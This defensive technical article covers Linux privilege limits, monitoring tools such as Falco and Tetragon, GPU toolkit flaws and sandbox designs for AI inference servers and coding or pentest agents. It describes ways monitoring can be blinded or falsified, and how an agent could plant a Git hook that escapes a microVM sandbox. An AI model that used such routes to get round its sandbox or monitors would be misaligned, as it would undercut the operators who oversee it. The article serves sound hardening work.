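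In practice, the node needs at least Linux 6.3, containerd 2.0 or CRI-O 1.25, and runc 1.2 or crun 1.9. The pod can't share the host's network, process or IPC namespace, or use raw disks. It also can't mount NFS, a common type of network storage, because Linux's NFS client doesn't support ID-mapped mounts.

These mounts translate file ownership, so user 0 in the pod appears as the owner of files that belong to user 0 on the disk. Without them, the kubelet had to change the owner of every file on a volume, so pods with large volumes started slowly. But the translation also means that a user namespace doesn't protect files in a volume. If an operator shares a root-owned directory through hostPath, root in the pod can have the owner's access to it, unlike in the remapped container described earlier. Root in the pod could then leave a setuid-root program there for someone on the node to run.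 Baseline's ban on hostPath therefore still matters for these pods.

Kubernetes relaxes some security rules for pods that run in their own user namespace. Pod Security Admission no longer checks runAsNonRoot or runAsUser for these pods, even under Restricted, because root in such a pod is never root on the node. Under Baseline, it also stops checking procMount. The rules on capabilities and privilege escalation do not change. A pod that adds CAP_SYS_ADMIN inside its own user namespace still fails Baseline, although the capability is much weaker there.

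For a code-execution tool that has to install system packages, Baseline with a user namespace may be more practical than Restricted. Package managers are designed to run as root, and often need to change file owners or switch users. Restricted allows a pod with a user namespace to run as root but still removes the capabilities for those operations. Under Baseline, root keeps the runtime's default capabilities, confined to the pod's namespace. However, unlike Restricted, Baseline leaves open the risk that a flawed setuid program can make an ordinary user root in the pod.

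The kubelet and the container runtime, which create the pod, normally run as root on the node, outside the pod's user namespace. Kubernetes (2026) lists flaws in that software, including one that let a pod with a gitRepo volume make the kubelet execute commands as root. The Restricted policy excludes gitRepo volumes, but Baseline allows them. A mode that runs the kubelet itself in a user namespace reached beta in Kubernetes 1.37.

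## How can an operator check what a running process holds?

A pod that passes its admission policy can still run with more privilege than its owner expects. Runtimes grant different default capabilities, and an exception approved for one job can stay in place after the job ends. A process's privileges can also change after it starts, if it executes a setuid program or creates a user namespace. The operator has to check the kernel's record of a process to find out what privileges it holds now.

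### Reading the status file

Linux presents that record as a text file, /proc/PID/status, where PID is the process's number. This command prints the relevant lines for process 4711:

```
grep -E '^(Uid|Cap|NoNewPrivs|Seccomp)' /proc/4711/status
```

The manual page *proc_pid_status(5)* explains the fields. Uid lists the real, effective, saved and filesystem user IDs. CapInh, CapPrm, CapEff, CapBnd and CapAmb are the five capability sets, in the same hexadecimal form as Docker's default mask. NoNewPrivs is 1 if the flag is on. Seccomp is 0 if the process has no restrictions on its system calls, 1 in a strict mode that permits only a handful, and 2 if it has a filter.

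The manual's own sample, from an ordinary shell, makes a good unsafe reading. The safe one below is what the Restricted version of the code-runner pod should produce:

| Line | Code-runner under Restricted | The manual's sample shell |
|---|---|---|
| Uid | 1000 1000 1000 1000 | 1000 1000 1000 1000 |
| CapInh, CapPrm, CapEff, CapAmb | All zero | All zero |
| CapBnd | 0000000000000000 | ffffffffffffffff |
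| NoNewPrivs | 1 | 0 |
| Seccomp | 2 | 0 |

An operator who looked only at CapEff would think these two processes equally harmless, since neither can use any capability at the moment. But if the sample shell executes a setuid-root program, that program receives every capability, and no filter limits its system calls. This is normal for a person's login shell and unsafe for a shell that runs a model's commands. (The sample has all 64 bits on, although Linux defines only 41 capabilities. On a current kernel a full set usually appears as 000001ffffffffff.)

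A 2 on the Seccomp line means only that a filter exists, and a filter can allow nearly everything. The masks also don't show which user namespace the capabilities apply in. To check, the operator can run `readlink /proc/4711/ns/user` on the host and compare the result with the result for process 1. If they match, the process's capabilities apply in the host's initial user namespace.

An operator can easily check the wrong process. A shell opened with `kubectl exec` is a new process with its own settings, so /proc/self/status describes that shell or the command it runs, not the application. The application is usually process 1 inside a container with its own process namespace. An agent's commands may run in yet another process, which is the most important one to check. Threads in the same process can also have different settings, and each thread has its own status file under /proc/PID/task.

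Once NoNewPrivs and Seccomp show safe values, those values persist for the process and its descendants. CapBnd can't grow while the process stays in its user namespace, but a process that creates a new user namespace gets a full bounding set there. If a sandboxed process started with an empty CapBnd and now shows 000001ffffffffff, it has probably created a user namespace.

### Searching an image

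The privilege a process could gain also depends on the files it can execute. Two commands list them, the first for setuid and setgid bits and the second for file capabilities:

```
find / -xdev -type f -perm /6000 -ls
getcap -r / 2>/dev/null
```

In the output of find, a setuid file has an s in place of the owner's x, as in `-rwsr-xr-x`. A getcap line such as `/usr/bin/ping cap_net_raw=ep` means that CAP_NET_RAW is in the file's permitted set and the effective bit is on.

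Both commands should run as root, because an ordinary user can't search every directory. Many small images don't include getcap, and an image from an untrusted source could contain an altered find. The operator can avoid both problems by mounting the image's files on another machine and running that machine's tools on them. The `-xdev` option keeps find on one filesystem, so the operator has to search volumes separately. A package that an agent installs later can add setuid files, so a clean scan of the image doesn't rule them out in a running container.

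### Monitoring events as they happen

A setuid program may run for a fraction of a second, between two readings of the status file. Catching it requires a monitor that records events. Linux has one built in, the audit subsystem, which sends records to a log through a background service called auditd. This rule covers setuid-root programs:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve -C uid!=euid -F euid=0 -k setuid-root
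```

With this audit rule, the kernel records an execve call by a 64-bit program if the effective user ID is 0 and the real user ID is different when the call ends. The rule doesn't match a program that gains only file capabilities, because the program's user IDs stay the same.

Audit records events but doesn't interpret them, so operators often search the records with other software. Elastic's *Privilege Escalation via CAP_CHOWN/CAP_FOWNER Capabilities* is one such search and can use auditd's data. It looks for a process that has either capability, followed by a change in the ownership of a suspicious file. The search runs every five minutes, so an alert may arrive minutes after the change.

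Falco, an open-source monitor, matches system calls against rules as they occur. Its rules vary in maturity. Falco (2025) counted 90, of which only the 25 "stable" ones came with the standard package. These include rules for loading a kernel module from a container and for running an executable that wasn't in the container's image. Most of the rules closest to setuid and capabilities are "incubating", and an operator has to install them separately. According to Falco's *Default Rules*, they report:

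- a call to setuid by a program that isn't running as root and isn't on a list of exceptions such as sudo and su
- a chmod command or call that sets the setuid or setgid bit on a file
- a container that starts with an unusually powerful set of capabilities
- a call to unshare, which creates namespaces, by a containerised process without CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

The rule for setuid calls doesn't record the execution of setuid files, because a setuid program gets its owner's user ID during execve, without calling setuid.

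Tetragon, another open-source monitor, does report that event. Tetragon's *Policy Library* shows user 1000 running sudo. The event lists the real user ID as 1000, the effective user ID as 0, and the setuid bit as the cause of the change. A similar event shows that ping gained CAP_NET_RAW from its file. Neither event needs a custom policy, but the operator must first turn on credential monitoring by changing the relevant settings from false to true, as Tetragon's *Privileged execution* explains.

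Tetragon can also attach to commit_creds, the kernel function that installs a process's new user IDs and capabilities. Tetragon's *Monitor Process Credentials changes at the Kernel layer* gives an example in which a process in a pod runs as user 11 and executes a setuid copy of su. The event shows all the process's user IDs becoming 0 and its permitted and effective sets gaining Docker's 14 default capabilities. It also shows that the pod is in the host's user namespace, so the process is also user 0 on the host. Monitoring commit_creds covers every normal route to new credentials, and a program can't falsify the record by altering a system call's arguments. However, it produces many events, which the operator has to filter.

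Tetragon records the kernel's checks when a process tries to use a capability. In an example from Tetragon's *Security Profiles*, root in a container runs dmesg, which prints the kernel's log. The kernel checks for CAP_SYSLOG, doesn't find it and refuses the request. The recorded event contains the capability's name, the user namespace and the result of the check.

| Event | Tool | What the rule means |
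|---|---|---|
| Execution of a setuid-root file | Linux audit | Record an execve that ends with effective user ID 0 and a different real ID |
| Execution of a setuid file or one with capabilities | Tetragon | Report any privilege the process gained from the file |
| Call to setuid | Falco | Report the call unless root or a known program made it |
| Change of credentials | Tetragon | Report the new IDs and capabilities whenever the kernel installs them |
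| Use of a capability | Tetragon | Report each check and whether it succeeded |

### Detection and enforcement

Audit and Falco only report events. iximiuz Labs' Kubernetes course *Lesson in Kubelings* says of Falco, "it pages, it doesn't block". A separate program can respond to Falco's alerts, for example by stopping a pod. Falco Talon's *Overview* says the software reacts within milliseconds but describes it as alpha. Even a fast response comes after the event, and a program may need only a few milliseconds to read a key.

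Tetragon's *Enforcement* describes two ways Tetragon can act during an event. A policy can override a function's return value, so the kernel doesn't carry out the operation and the caller receives an error. A policy can also send the process a signal, such as SIGKILL to end it. A process killed during a write may still have written its data, so *Enforcement* recommends using both methods when the operation must not complete.

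Overriding generally works only for system calls and security checks. Since commit_creds is neither, a policy that has to prevent a change of credentials must act earlier. Elastic's container monitor faces a similar constraint. In describing it, Haesbaert preferred to refuse an operation through a security-module hook, but explored killing the process instead on older kernels and on processors that didn't support the hook.

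An operator rarely needs a monitor to block privilege gains from setuid files. The no_new_privs flag already prevents them, adds almost no overhead and doesn't depend on a rule being correct. A monitor is more useful for finding containers where someone forgot to set the flag.

Some newer tools check an agent's actions before they reach the kernel. *Introducing Prempti* (Grasso) describes an experimental project that applies Falco rules to a coding agent's tool calls. Prempti can allow a call, deny it or ask the user. It also has a monitor-only mode, so operators can learn what the agent normally does before they turn on blocking. But it evaluates each call only as the agent declares it. If an agent compiles and runs a program, Prempti receives those two commands but no information about what the program then does. One of its sample rules looks for certain text in a shell command, so that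 rule has the same weakness as the command denylists that ShellSieve tested. Grasso says Prempti is not a sandbox and recommends using it alongside one.

### False alarms and narrower baselines

Most privilege gains on an ordinary server are legitimate. Administrators use sudo, scheduled jobs change user, and package managers run as root. Container software also generates routine events. In Tetragon's sample output, runc produces several by switching to user ID 0 and setting capabilities while it prepares a process.

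The usual remedy is a list of exceptions. Elastic's *Privilege Escalation via CAP_SETUID/SETGID Capabilities* suggests excluding sudo and pkexec where administrators use them regularly, along with the command lines of known automation, including scripts run by Python. This is sensible on a general server, but in an agent's sandbox it could hide the activity the operator wants to see, because much of the code a model writes is Python and the agent may call sudo itself. An exception there should name a particular image, user and parent process.

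Package installation causes the same problem. One of Falco's incubating rules reports any package manager that starts in a container, and its stable rule on new executables can fire when someone runs a program that wasn't in the image. Either alert deserves attention on an inference server, but a coding agent may trigger both many times an hour by installing libraries and compiling tests. If the team puts the common packages in the image and lets the agent install the rest under its ordinary user ID, no task needs sudo. The operator can then silence the package alerts for that image and still treat every setuid execution as suspicious.

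The baseline, or the behaviour an operator accepts as normal, can be narrower for a model-running process than for a general server. An inference server usually runs one program under one user ID. After start-up it has no reason to execute a setuid file, change its credentials or create a user namespace, so the baseline for these events is zero. Commands in a tool sandbox are much less predictable, but the baseline for privilege gains can still be zero. The operator can notice that a command made a process root without judging whether the command looks malicious.

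Tetragon's documentation suggests recording capability checks to decide which capabilities a container needs. However, neither a refused check nor a successful one proves that the application needs the capability. The application may work without a capability it was refused, and a successful check may not have been for something the application needs. For example, when a process asks for memory, the kernel may check for CAP_SYS_ADMIN only to decide whether the process can draw on a reserve. The reliable test is to remove the capability in a trial deployment and run the application's normal work, including start-up, shutdown and error handling.

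### What monitoring can miss

Falco and Tetragon normally collect events through BPF programs in the host's kernel, and audit is part of that kernel. An attacker who can run code in the kernel can stop the collection or falsify the results. Interfering with these tools sometimes requires less access. According to the Linux man-pages, CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL, which Docker does not grant by default, allows a process to turn auditing off and change its rules. Someone with sufficient rights in the cluster can delete a Tetragon policy with one command.

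Sending events to another machine as soon as they occur protects the records made before a compromise. It also lets the operator set an alarm for a node that stops sending events. Neither helps if the attacker keeps sending plausible events. The first sign of a kernel exploit may also be an ordinary system call that no rule covers.

File-integrity checks compare a file's current hash, a short value computed from its contents, with one stored earlier. A check that reads the disk directly, or examines the image in its registry, misses a change made only in the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copy of file data. The kernel flaw Copy Fail allowed such a change. An ordinary read goes through the page cache and can return the altered contents, but once the kernel discards that copy, the next read fetches the original from disk and the hash matches again.

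Searching for setuid files doesn't reveal the change either, because the altered program keeps its owner and mode. Tetragon would still report its execution, but the event would look like a routine run of a familiar program. It would stand out only in a container whose baseline contains no setuid executions.

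## Which AI workloads ask for more privilege, and why?

Running a model takes very little privilege. An inference server reads the model's parameters, does arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU) and answers requests over the network, all of which an ordinary user may do. The tasks that need more privilege are supporting ones, such as installing a driver, attaching storage or letting an agent change its own environment. Each needs only a few permissions, but an operator who gets a "permission denied" error may turn on privileged mode because it removes the error without the work of finding the missing permission.

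| Task | Common request | Operation that needs it | Narrower alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a GPU | Privileged mode | Opening the GPU's device files | Allow only those device files |
| Installing a GPU driver | Privileged mode | Loading a kernel module | Install the driver on the host |
| Profiling a GPU | CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Reading performance counters | Change a driver setting on a machine reserved for profiling |
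| Pinning memory for fast networking | CAP_IPC_LOCK | Locking more memory than the process's limit allows | Raise the limit |
| Mounting remote storage | CAP_SYS_ADMIN or privileged mode | Mounting a filesystem | Mount it on the host, or read the data over the network |
| Building or nesting containers | Privileged mode or the host's Docker socket | Creating namespaces and mounts | A rootless builder or a separate build service |
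| Installing packages | sudo | Writing to files that root owns | Prepare the image, or install into the user's own directory |

### How a GPU enters a container

A program uses an NVIDIA GPU by opening device files such as /dev/nvidia0 and sending requests to the driver in the kernel. It needs no Linux capability to do this, but it does need ordinary permission on the files, which most systems give to every user, and the container's device control group must allow access to the devices. Privileged mode meets both conditions, but it also gives the container access to every other device on the host, including the disks.

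Installing the driver requires CAP_SYS_MODULE because it involves loading a kernel module, and that capability is close to root on the whole host. NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which manages GPU software on Kubernetes nodes, can install the driver from a privileged container. This is reasonable if administrators can't prepare the host in advance, since the container runs neither a model nor an agent's code. NVIDIA's driver packages also include nvidia-modprobe, a small setuid-root program that loads the module when an ordinary user's program first needs it. It can't do so from a container that lacks CAP_SYS_MODULE, so the host has to load the module before the container starts.

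The driver also has libraries that run inside the application. Their version must match the kernel module, so an image can't carry a copy that works on every host. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit takes them from the host instead:

1. A user asks for a GPU, for example with Docker's `--gpus` option.
2. The toolkit adds hooks to the container's OCI configuration. A hook is a command that the low-level runtime runs at a set point in a container's life.
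3. Runc creates the container's namespaces and runs the hooks as root. They add the device files and libraries to the container's file tree and update the index that programs use to find libraries.
4. Runc drops the container's capabilities, applies its other limits and starts its program.

The toolkit has a newer mode based on the Container Device Interface (CDI). A file prepared in advance lists the devices and libraries, and the container runtime adds most of them itself, though hooks still do some of the setup.

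### A helper that resembles a setuid program

The container gets its GPU without any privilege of its own because the toolkit's hooks use their privilege to provide it. The hooks resemble a setuid-root program such as passwd, which also runs as root for someone less trusted. The adversary for passwd is the person who starts it, whereas for the toolkit it is whoever built the image, because that person chooses the files, links and environment variables that the hooks process.

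A container's own limits don't restrict these hooks. An operator can drop every capability, turn on no_new_privs and run the container as user 1000, but runc applies those settings to the container's process after the hooks have finished.

In September 2024, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw of this kind, CVE-2024-0132. The toolkit checked something and later used it without making sure it hadn't changed. A crafted image could exploit this gap to reach the host's filesystem. According to CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, the flaw affected the toolkit up to version 1.16.1 and the GPU Operator up to 24.6.1. Versions 1.16.2 and 24.6.2 fixed it. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) adds that the toolkit was vulnerable in its default configuration but not when it used CDI.

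Setuid programs have had the same problem for decades. A program running as root checks that its caller may write to a file, then opens the file by name, but the caller has swapped in a different file between the two steps. An operator can protect a container from all such setuid programs by setting no_new_privs. To protect against the problem in the toolkit, the operator can update it and control which images may run.

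The repair took more than one attempt. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359* describes a later flaw in nearly the same words. The vulnerability database GCVE connects that flaw with a feature that takes compatibility libraries from the image. These libraries let an application built for a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs, run with an older driver. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 1.17.4 of the toolkit stopped mounting the libraries by default. Some applications needed them, so version 1.17.5 restored the feature through a new hook, enable-cuda-compat.

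### The hook that trusted its environment

Researchers at the security company Wiz found the next flaw, CVE-2025-23266, and reported it through the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest in May 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the hook ran as a privileged process on the host but inherited environment variables from the container image. Some environment variables determine which libraries a program loads, so the image's author could run their own code as root on the host. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to a failure to restrict those variables before the hook started.

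NVIDIA rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 in its July 2025 bulletin, which CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces. The flaw affected the toolkit up to version 1.17.7 and the GPU Operator up to 25.3.0, and versions 1.17.8 and 25.3.1 fixed it. Administrators who couldn't update could turn off the enable-cuda-compat hook.

The bulletin qualifies its list of affected versions with "CDI mode only for versions prior to 1.17.5". This could mean that older versions were vulnerable only in CDI mode, or that CDI mode was vulnerable only in older versions. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23267*, on a companion flaw in the same bulletin, treats CDI mode in later versions as safe, which fits the second reading. The distinction doesn't matter on systems updated to 1.17.8.

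Linux has long protected setuid programs against this kind of interference. When execve raises a program's privilege, the kernel sets a flag that puts the dynamic loader into secure-execution mode, in which it ignores or restricts dangerous environment variables. According to Arch Linux's copy of the loader's manual page, the usual triggers are a difference between the real and effective IDs, or a file that gives capabilities to a non-root user. A security module can also trigger it. Kerrisk's *ld.so.8* adds that the loader removes the ignored variables from the environment, so programs that the setuid program starts don't receive them either.

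None of the usual triggers for secure-execution mode applied to NVIDIA's hook. A root process started it, so its real and effective user IDs were both 0 and it gained no privilege at execve. The kernel couldn't detect that the environment variables came from someone less trusted. Software that starts a root helper on another person's behalf therefore has to remove unsafe environment variables itself.

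Wiz considered the risk greatest in cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPUs. An operator who runs only their own images is less exposed, though an attacker might still tamper with an image before it reaches them. Code that an agent runs in an existing container can't influence the hook, which has already run, unless the agent can also choose images and start containers from them.

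### Profiling, pinned memory and storage

Developers profile a GPU to find out why a model runs slowly. Detailed profilers read the hardware's performance counters, which NVIDIA's driver restricts to administrators by default because they can leak information about other users' work. Adding CAP_SYS_ADMIN to the container allows access to the counters, but it also gives the training code every other power in that capability. An administrator can instead set a driver option that opens the counters to all users. On a shared machine this would again expose users' work to each other, so the option suits a machine reserved for profiling. A trace that only records when each GPU operation starts and ends usually doesn't need the counters.

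Large training jobs run on many machines and often exchange data through remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads and writes a process's memory directly. The kernel has to lock that memory in place, but it limits how much an ordinary process may lock. CAP_IPC_LOCK removes that limit. Docker can raise the limit with `--ulimit memlock`, so the container doesn't need the capability. Kubernetes pod specifications have traditionally had no such option, so teams add CAP_IPC_LOCK, which Kubernetes's Baseline policy rejects. An administrator can instead raise the limit in the container runtime's service settings.

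CAP_IPC_LOCK is less risky to grant than the other privileges here. It doesn't give the container access to anyone else's files or processes, and the container's memory limit still applies. However, it doesn't help in a pod with its own user namespace, because the kernel checks for it in the initial user namespace.

Training data often sits in remote storage, but many programs are easier to use if they can read it as ordinary files. Tools based on FUSE, which lets a normal program provide a filesystem, make this possible. Mounting the filesystem requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN and access to /dev/fuse. On a normal machine, ordinary users can mount it through fusermount, FUSE's setuid-root helper, but in a default Docker container fusermount also lacks CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Docker's AppArmor profile forbids mounting as well, so adding the capability may not be enough, and users turn on privileged mode out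 of frustration.

A storage driver on the node can mount the data and pass it to the container as an ordinary volume. The driver itself normally needs high privilege, but then one component holds that privilege for the whole node instead of each training job holding it. An application that can download its data over the network needs no mount.

### Containers inside containers

A coding agent may need to build and run a container image to test its work. The two common shortcuts are to run a second Docker daemon in a privileged container, or to share the socket that programs use to control the host's daemon. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) describes both as compromising the isolation. Sharing the socket gives the agent the daemon's power over the host, even though the container gains no capabilities.

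Rootless builders, such as Buildah, build images in a user namespace. They usually need to map more than one user ID, so they call newuidmap, a helper with the setuid bit or a file capability. If the container has no_new_privs on, the helper gains no extra privileges and the build may fail. A separate build service avoids this conflict by taking the agent's source files and returning an image. The service needs strong isolation of its own, because the build instructions are also unreviewed code.

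Developers also nest sandboxes to separate jobs from one another. Suppose a service runs many short jobs in one container and wants each job to see only its own processes. It needs a new process namespace for each, with a new /proc mounted in it. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) explains that this mount requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN unless the sandbox also uses a user namespace, and that developers often turn on privileged mode to get it. They gain a layer between the jobs and lose several between the container and the host:

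| Layer | Docker's defaults | Privileged mode |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding set | 14 capabilities | All 41 |
| Seccomp | Docker's filter | No filter |
| AppArmor, where the host uses it | Docker's profile | No profile |
| Devices | A few basic ones, such as /dev/null | All the host's devices |
| /proc and /sys | Partly hidden or read-only | Visible and writable |
| Process, mount and network namespaces | The container's own | The container's own |

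This arrangement is defensible if a small launcher is the only program that uses the extra privilege. The launcher can start every job with an empty bounding set, no_new_privs and a strict seccomp filter, so the jobs may be at least as restricted as in an ordinary container. But it has to apply these restrictions correctly every time, because a job that escapes the inner sandbox lands in a container with access to the host's disks. Shayon.dev describes the result as arguably weaker than a standard container, which seems right if the launcher only separates the jobs' process lists.

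Adding CAP_SYS_ADMIN alone is better than privileged mode because the device restrictions remain, but Docker's seccomp filter then permits more system calls. In Kubernetes, a pod with its own user namespace can set `procMount: Unmasked`, which exposes all of /proc and lets a nested sandbox mount its own /proc. The pod also needs a seccomp profile that permits new namespaces. This takes more work to configure, but the privileges it grants apply only inside the pod's user namespace.

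### Agents that use sudo

Many agent images give the agent's user passwordless sudo so the agent can install system packages. Sudo works only if the operator leaves no_new_privs off. The package manager then uses capabilities such as CAP_CHOWN and CAP_SETUID, which Docker grants by default.

Allowing sudo to run only the package manager does little to limit the damage, because packages can contain installation scripts that run as root. An agent that can choose any package can choose or build one with a script of its own, which amounts to having root in the container.

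Most of what a coding agent installs doesn't need root, because Python and JavaScript packages can go in a directory that the agent's user owns. If the agent needs system packages that the image lacks, a disposable container in its own user namespace is a reasonable place to allow sudo, as long as the container holds no secrets and shares no important files.

### Agents that test security

Agents that look for weaknesses in other systems ask for more than coding agents do. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, listed the extra access that eight open-source agents of this type give their containers. In these systems an orchestrator runs the model's loop, and a worker executes its commands:

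| Agent | Capabilities or mode | Other access |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | NET_ADMIN, NET_RAW; privileged mode (orchestrator only) | Host's network, no seccomp filter; root's SSH directory and, in development, Docker's socket (orchestrator only) |
| PentAGI | None listed | Docker's socket (orchestrator only) |
| PentestAgent | Privileged mode, NET_ADMIN, SYS_ADMIN | A shared configuration directory |
| PentestGPT | NET_ADMIN | A network tunnel device, an address for the host, passwordless sudo |
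| RedAmon | NET_ADMIN, NET_RAW, SYS_PTRACE | No seccomp filter or AppArmor profile; an address for the host (orchestrator only) |
| STRIX | NET_ADMIN, NET_RAW | An address for the host |
| DarkMoon | NET_ADMIN, NET_RAW | Host's network, Docker's socket, a directory of Kubernetes credentials |
| AIRecon | NET_ADMIN, NET_RAW | Host's network, passwordless sudo |

The researchers also found that the worker processes of every agent they tested ran with root privileges in the container, which they attribute to the agents' tools. A network scanner, for example, may have to build unusual packets to identify a remote machine's operating system, and such tools are commonly designed to run as root.

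CAP_NET_RAW is one of Docker's 14 default capabilities, although Pasquini and colleagues write that Docker containers can't use raw sockets by default. Adding the capability explicitly has no effect unless the operator has dropped it or uses a runtime with a smaller default set. PentestAgent's two capabilities are also redundant, because privileged mode already includes them.

CAP_NET_ADMIN matters most in CAI, DarkMoon and AIRecon, which also use the host's network and so can change the host's firewall and routes. An operator who needs a tunnel to the system under test could run the tunnel in a separate container and let the worker share that container's network, without giving the worker CAP_NET_ADMIN. If no_new_privs is off, a scanner that needs only raw packets can have CAP_NET_RAW as a file capability, so the rest of the worker can run as an ordinary user.

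### What suppliers recommend or ship

Suppliers of agents and sandboxes disagree about how much privilege an agent should have:

| Product or guidance | Drops capabilities? | Sets no_new_privs? | Runs as a non-root user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's example container | Yes, all | Yes | Yes, as user 1000 |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| OpenAI's Codex command-line tool | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
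| Docker Sandboxes | No | Not specified | No, the agent is root in a microVM |

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the strictest settings, as an example for operators to adapt rather than a default. The container also has a read-only root filesystem, a seccomp filter and no network access except through a proxy outside the container. Its temporary directories use the nosuid and noexec mount options. The example mounts the project's code read-only, which suits an agent that only analyses code. For an agent that edits code, an operator can make the project writable without loosening any of the three settings in the table.

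OpenShell is an early-stage NVIDIA project that puts each agent in a sandbox with a network proxy. According to Red Hat, the sandbox runs the agent as an unprivileged user, drops capabilities, applies a seccomp filter and restricts file access through Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process limit its own access to files. Red Hat's description does not list the dropped capabilities.

Shayon.dev lists three modes for Codex: read-only, workspace-write (the default) and danger-full-access. It notes that network access is off by default and compares the approach to that of Cursor, a code editor whose agent uses Landlock and seccomp on Linux. An unprivileged process has to set no_new_privs before it can use either one. If Codex applies them the same way from a developer's account, its commands run with that flag set, so they can't use sudo.

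Docker Sandboxes takes the opposite approach. It gives the agent root, sudo and its own Docker daemon inside a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A member of the company's Docker Captain programme wrote in Docker's article that he at first thought this had to be a mistake. He came to believe that dropping capabilities inside the virtual machine would solve the wrong problem, because the agent legitimately needs to install packages and build images, and what matters is which system the agent's actions affect.

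The case for convenience is strong. A developer whose agent keeps failing on permissions may give it full access to the laptop, which is worse than root in a disposable environment. Constant approval requests have a similar effect because people stop reading them. Well-chosen limits can make an agent easier to use. According to shayon.dev, Cursor's sandbox reduced interruptions by roughly 40% compared with asking before every command. The Docker author built the same project in a sandbox in 1 minute 29 seconds and on his laptop in 1 minute 45 seconds. He attributed the difference to noise, and a single comparison in an article promoting the product shows only that any slowdown was small for his project.

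His argument depends on the separate kernel, so it doesn't justify giving an agent root in an ordinary container on a shared host. Even in a microVM, the agent and the developer share the project's directory. An agent can leave a script there that Git runs at the developer's next commit, outside the virtual machine and with all the developer's privileges.

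## How much have these limits stopped in practice?

Limits on setuid and capabilities have worked well against flaws in setuid programs but have had mixed results against kernel flaws. Their success depends mostly on what an attacker needs to exploit a flaw. If an operator withholds a capability, a process can sometimes still obtain it in its own user namespace. Exploiting Copy Fail, a kernel flaw disclosed in April 2026, required no capability.

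| Flaw | What went wrong | What the attacker needed | What blocks it in a container |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-4034 | pkexec assumed that it had at least one argument | The setuid program | no_new_privs, or removing the program |
| CVE-2025-32463 | sudo read configuration from a directory its caller chose | The setuid program | no_new_privs, or removing the program |
| CVE-2022-0492 | The kernel omitted a capability check | User ID 0, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN in any user namespace | Withholding CAP_SYS_ADMIN and blocking new user namespaces |
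| CVE-2026-72018 | The kernel didn't check the size of a write | CAP_NET_ADMIN in the initial user namespace | Withholding CAP_NET_ADMIN |
| CVE-2026-46300 (Fragnesia) | The kernel changed the cached copy of a file | CAP_NET_ADMIN in any user namespace | Withholding CAP_NET_ADMIN and blocking new user namespaces |
| CVE-2026-46331 | The kernel checked the range of a write too early | CAP_NET_ADMIN in any user namespace | Withholding CAP_NET_ADMIN and blocking new user namespaces |
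| CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) | The kernel changed the cached copy of a file | Access to the kernel's encryption interface | Blocking that interface |

### Flaws in setuid programs

Many Linux distributions install pkexec, a setuid-root program that runs a command as another user, much as sudo does. In January 2022 the security company Qualys disclosed CVE-2021-4034, a flaw that had been in pkexec since 2009. A program normally receives at least one argument, its own name, but pkexec didn't check for it. If a caller supplied no arguments, pkexec treated part of its environment as an argument and overwrote it. The caller could use this to restore a dangerous environment variable that the dynamic loader had removed, and so run their own code as root.

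Sudo's developers fixed a comparable flaw, CVE-2025-32463, in June 2025. One of sudo's options let the caller choose the directory that sudo would treat as the top of the file tree, an operation called chroot. The kernel denies chroot to ordinary users, but sudo runs as root and performed it for them before it had determined whether they were allowed to run anything. Sudo could then read configuration that the caller had written, which could make it load the caller's code.

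Inside a container, no_new_privs stops attacks through both flaws because the attacker's code gains no privileges, just as the setuid program in christophetd's test failed to become root. Deleting the program from the image or clearing its setuid bit works just as well. An operator who had taken either precaution before 2022 didn't need to know about the flaws or hurry to install the updates. An empty bounding set would have helped less, because the attacker's code would still have had user ID 0.

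An operator can't take these precautions if the agent needs sudo. If the agent has unrestricted passwordless sudo, the flaw in sudo gives it no new access, since it can already become root in the container. The flaw matters more where an operator relies on narrow sudo rules, because the attacker didn't need permission under any of them.

Docker has also failed to apply the flag. According to Certitude, a security consultancy, `docker exec` used to ignore the no-new-privileges option, and the bug also affected `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` in Kubernetes. A tool sandbox that ran each of a model's commands through `docker exec` would have been vulnerable, even though the status file of the container's main process would have shown the flag as on. Certitude confirmed the fix in Docker 18.09.7, but the bug is a good reason to check the flag on the process that runs the commands.

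### The missing check behind CVE-2022-0492

The first version of Linux's control groups lets an administrator name a program that the kernel will run as root on the host when a group becomes empty. Changing this setting should require CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the initial user namespace, but until early 2022 the kernel checked only the permissions of the file that holds the setting. Root owns that file, and root in a Docker container normally has the same user ID, 0, as root on the host.

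Docker normally gives a container a read-only view of its control groups. An attacker needed CAP_SYS_ADMIN to get a writable view, but the kernel accepted the capability even if the process held it only in a user namespace it had just created. Removing CAP_SYS_ADMIN from the bounding set therefore didn't stop the attack.

Other parts of Docker's default configuration did block the attack. Its seccomp filter doesn't let a container create a user namespace unless the container already has CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and its AppArmor profile forbids mounting. A container that ran as an ordinary user with no_new_privs on was also safe, because its processes couldn't become the owner of the file. Root containers with neither a seccomp filter nor a security module were at risk. In Kubernetes the seccomp filter is often missing, because a pod gets the runtime's filter only if its specification or the node's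 configuration enables it, and the Baseline standard doesn't require it.

### When the capability must apply on the host

Withholding a capability worked as intended with CVE-2026-72018. Some IBM mainframes let virtual machines exchange data directly through shared memory, and Linux has long had code for this. Recent kernels added a software substitute for the mainframe's hardware, so the same code now runs on ordinary x86 servers. NVD's *CVE-2026-72018 Detail* (2026) explains that the real hardware rejects a write beyond the end of a memory region, but the substitute copied the data without checking. The fix adds this check to the substitute.

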